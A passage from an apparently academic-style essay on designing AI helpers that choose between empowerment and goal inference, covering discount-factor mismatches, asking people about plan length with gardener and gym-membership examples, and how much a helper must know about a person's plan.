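Du and colleagues think their empowerment method could be combined with goal inference, and their gridworld results suggest one way to do it. Goal inference was faster when it worked, and its failures were easy to spot because the person stopped moving. A helper could begin with its best guess at the goal and switch to empowerment if the person made no progress for 20 steps. This works best when a wrong guess is easy to undo, as with moving a block but not with buying a one-way ticket.

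Zhao considered a different hybrid, in which the helper has one mode that maximizes empowerment and another that infers the person's goal and helps with it. A separate module would switch to the second mode when the person meant to commit to something. Zhao expected this to be problematic. The module's task is easier than full goal inference, since it only has to detect that a person is committing, not what they are committing to. But it still has to rely on behavior, and someone on a station platform may be leaving for good or seeing off a friend. If the module misses a real commitment, the helper obstructs it, and if it detects one that isn't there, the helper may assist with a loss the person didn't want.

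Goal inference also creates a difficulty when the helper's horizon differs from the person's. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that in nearly any environment that eventually ends, a reward learned from a person with one discount factor is too ambiguous to determine the right behavior for a planner with another, because a second reward always exists that fits the person's behavior equally well but leads the planner to act differently. The result is weaker for a person who looks exactly 3 steps ahead and a helper that looks 12 ahead, where it guarantees only that some environments have this problem. Either way, a designer can't safely infer what an impatient person wants and pass it to a patient helper without accounting for the difference in patience.

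### Asking

If behavior doesn't show how long a plan is, the helper can ask. The gardeners' example shows roughly when asking is worth the interruption. A wrong guess in either direction loses 2 bits. If half of all gardeners have short plans, a helper that guesses loses 1 bit on average. If 90% have short plans, it can fit the cover every time and lose 0.2 bits on average. Asking therefore makes most sense when people's plans vary a lot and the two kinds of help conflict.

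A gardener's estimate of how long a project will take doesn't need to be exact. The trellis scores higher at every look-ahead of 8 weeks or more, so a gardener who says 10 weeks for a project that takes 15 still gets the right help, but one who says 6 weeks for a project that takes 9 doesn't. If people tend to underestimate how long their projects will take, the designer could have the helper add a margin to their estimates.

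People also reveal less by giving a duration than by giving a goal. Someone saving money to leave a partner, or training for a job their employer doesn't know about, may be happy to say "about a year" and nothing more.

But the interruptions add up, as the repeated requests for confirmation did in Heitzig and Potham's model. Some people also have no plan yet, and asking may push them into inventing one.

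A harder problem is that people may give different answers at different times. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it costs 1 unit, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefit at the step after that is worth 30. The person weights a payoff t steps away by 1/(1 + t), a pattern called hyperbolic discounting, which fits human behavior better than a constant discount factor. At the counter, the whole plan is worth

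−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so buying and then exercising looks better than going home. A step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and the person would rather go home. They were honest at the counter about a three-step plan that they no longer want to follow.

A helper that holds the person to the first answer gets them to exercise, while one that follows the latest answer lets the membership go to waste. Skalse and Abate point out that "the best course of action" no longer has a single clear meaning for such a person. More data wouldn't settle it, because the question is which of the person's preferences should count. A sensible default is to follow the latest answer unless the person asked beforehand to be held to the earlier one. That rule is also a value judgment, but people can at least understand and change it.

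The designer also has to decide how the helper should use the answer. If a stated end date became the limit of the look-ahead, the helper would ignore everything after that date, as it did when the score counted only where the traveler was on day 30. It seems better to keep a longer look-ahead for the person's life in general and treat the stated end as permission to give up the options that reaching it closes off. When the van owner says that the sale is the aim, the helper stops penalizing the sale for the options it removes.

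### How much the helper has to know

A helper can't fit every plan without information about what people want. It sometimes needs to know how long a plan lasts, as with the gardeners, or what ends it, as with the van owner. A helper that accepts the sale as the end of the owner's plan has a belief about the owner's goal, so it isn't fully goal-agnostic, even if it got that belief from the owner instead of inferring it.

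Heitzig and Potham's helper avoids part of this problem by obeying orders. If it will sell the van when told to, it gets the missing information from the order and needs no belief about the sale before then. Obedience doesn't solve the gardeners' problem, because the gardener with the 12-week plan may never think to ask for a trellis.

A helper can match a person's plan without inferring their goals, but it does need some information about the plan, which the person's behavior alone often can't supply. For example, a helper can support the sale of a van or a 12-week crop without knowing the reason for it, provided that someone tells it how long the plan lasts and how it ends.

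A helper is more likely to need to know the purpose of a long plan than of a short one, because the purpose matters when a plan breaks down and the helper has to find a substitute. If a plan has a 2% chance of breaking down each week, a 3-week plan has a 6% chance of needing a substitute, a 12-week plan 22%, and a two-year course 88%. A helper for long projects will therefore probably have to ask about the purpose eventually, though it can wait until the plan fails.
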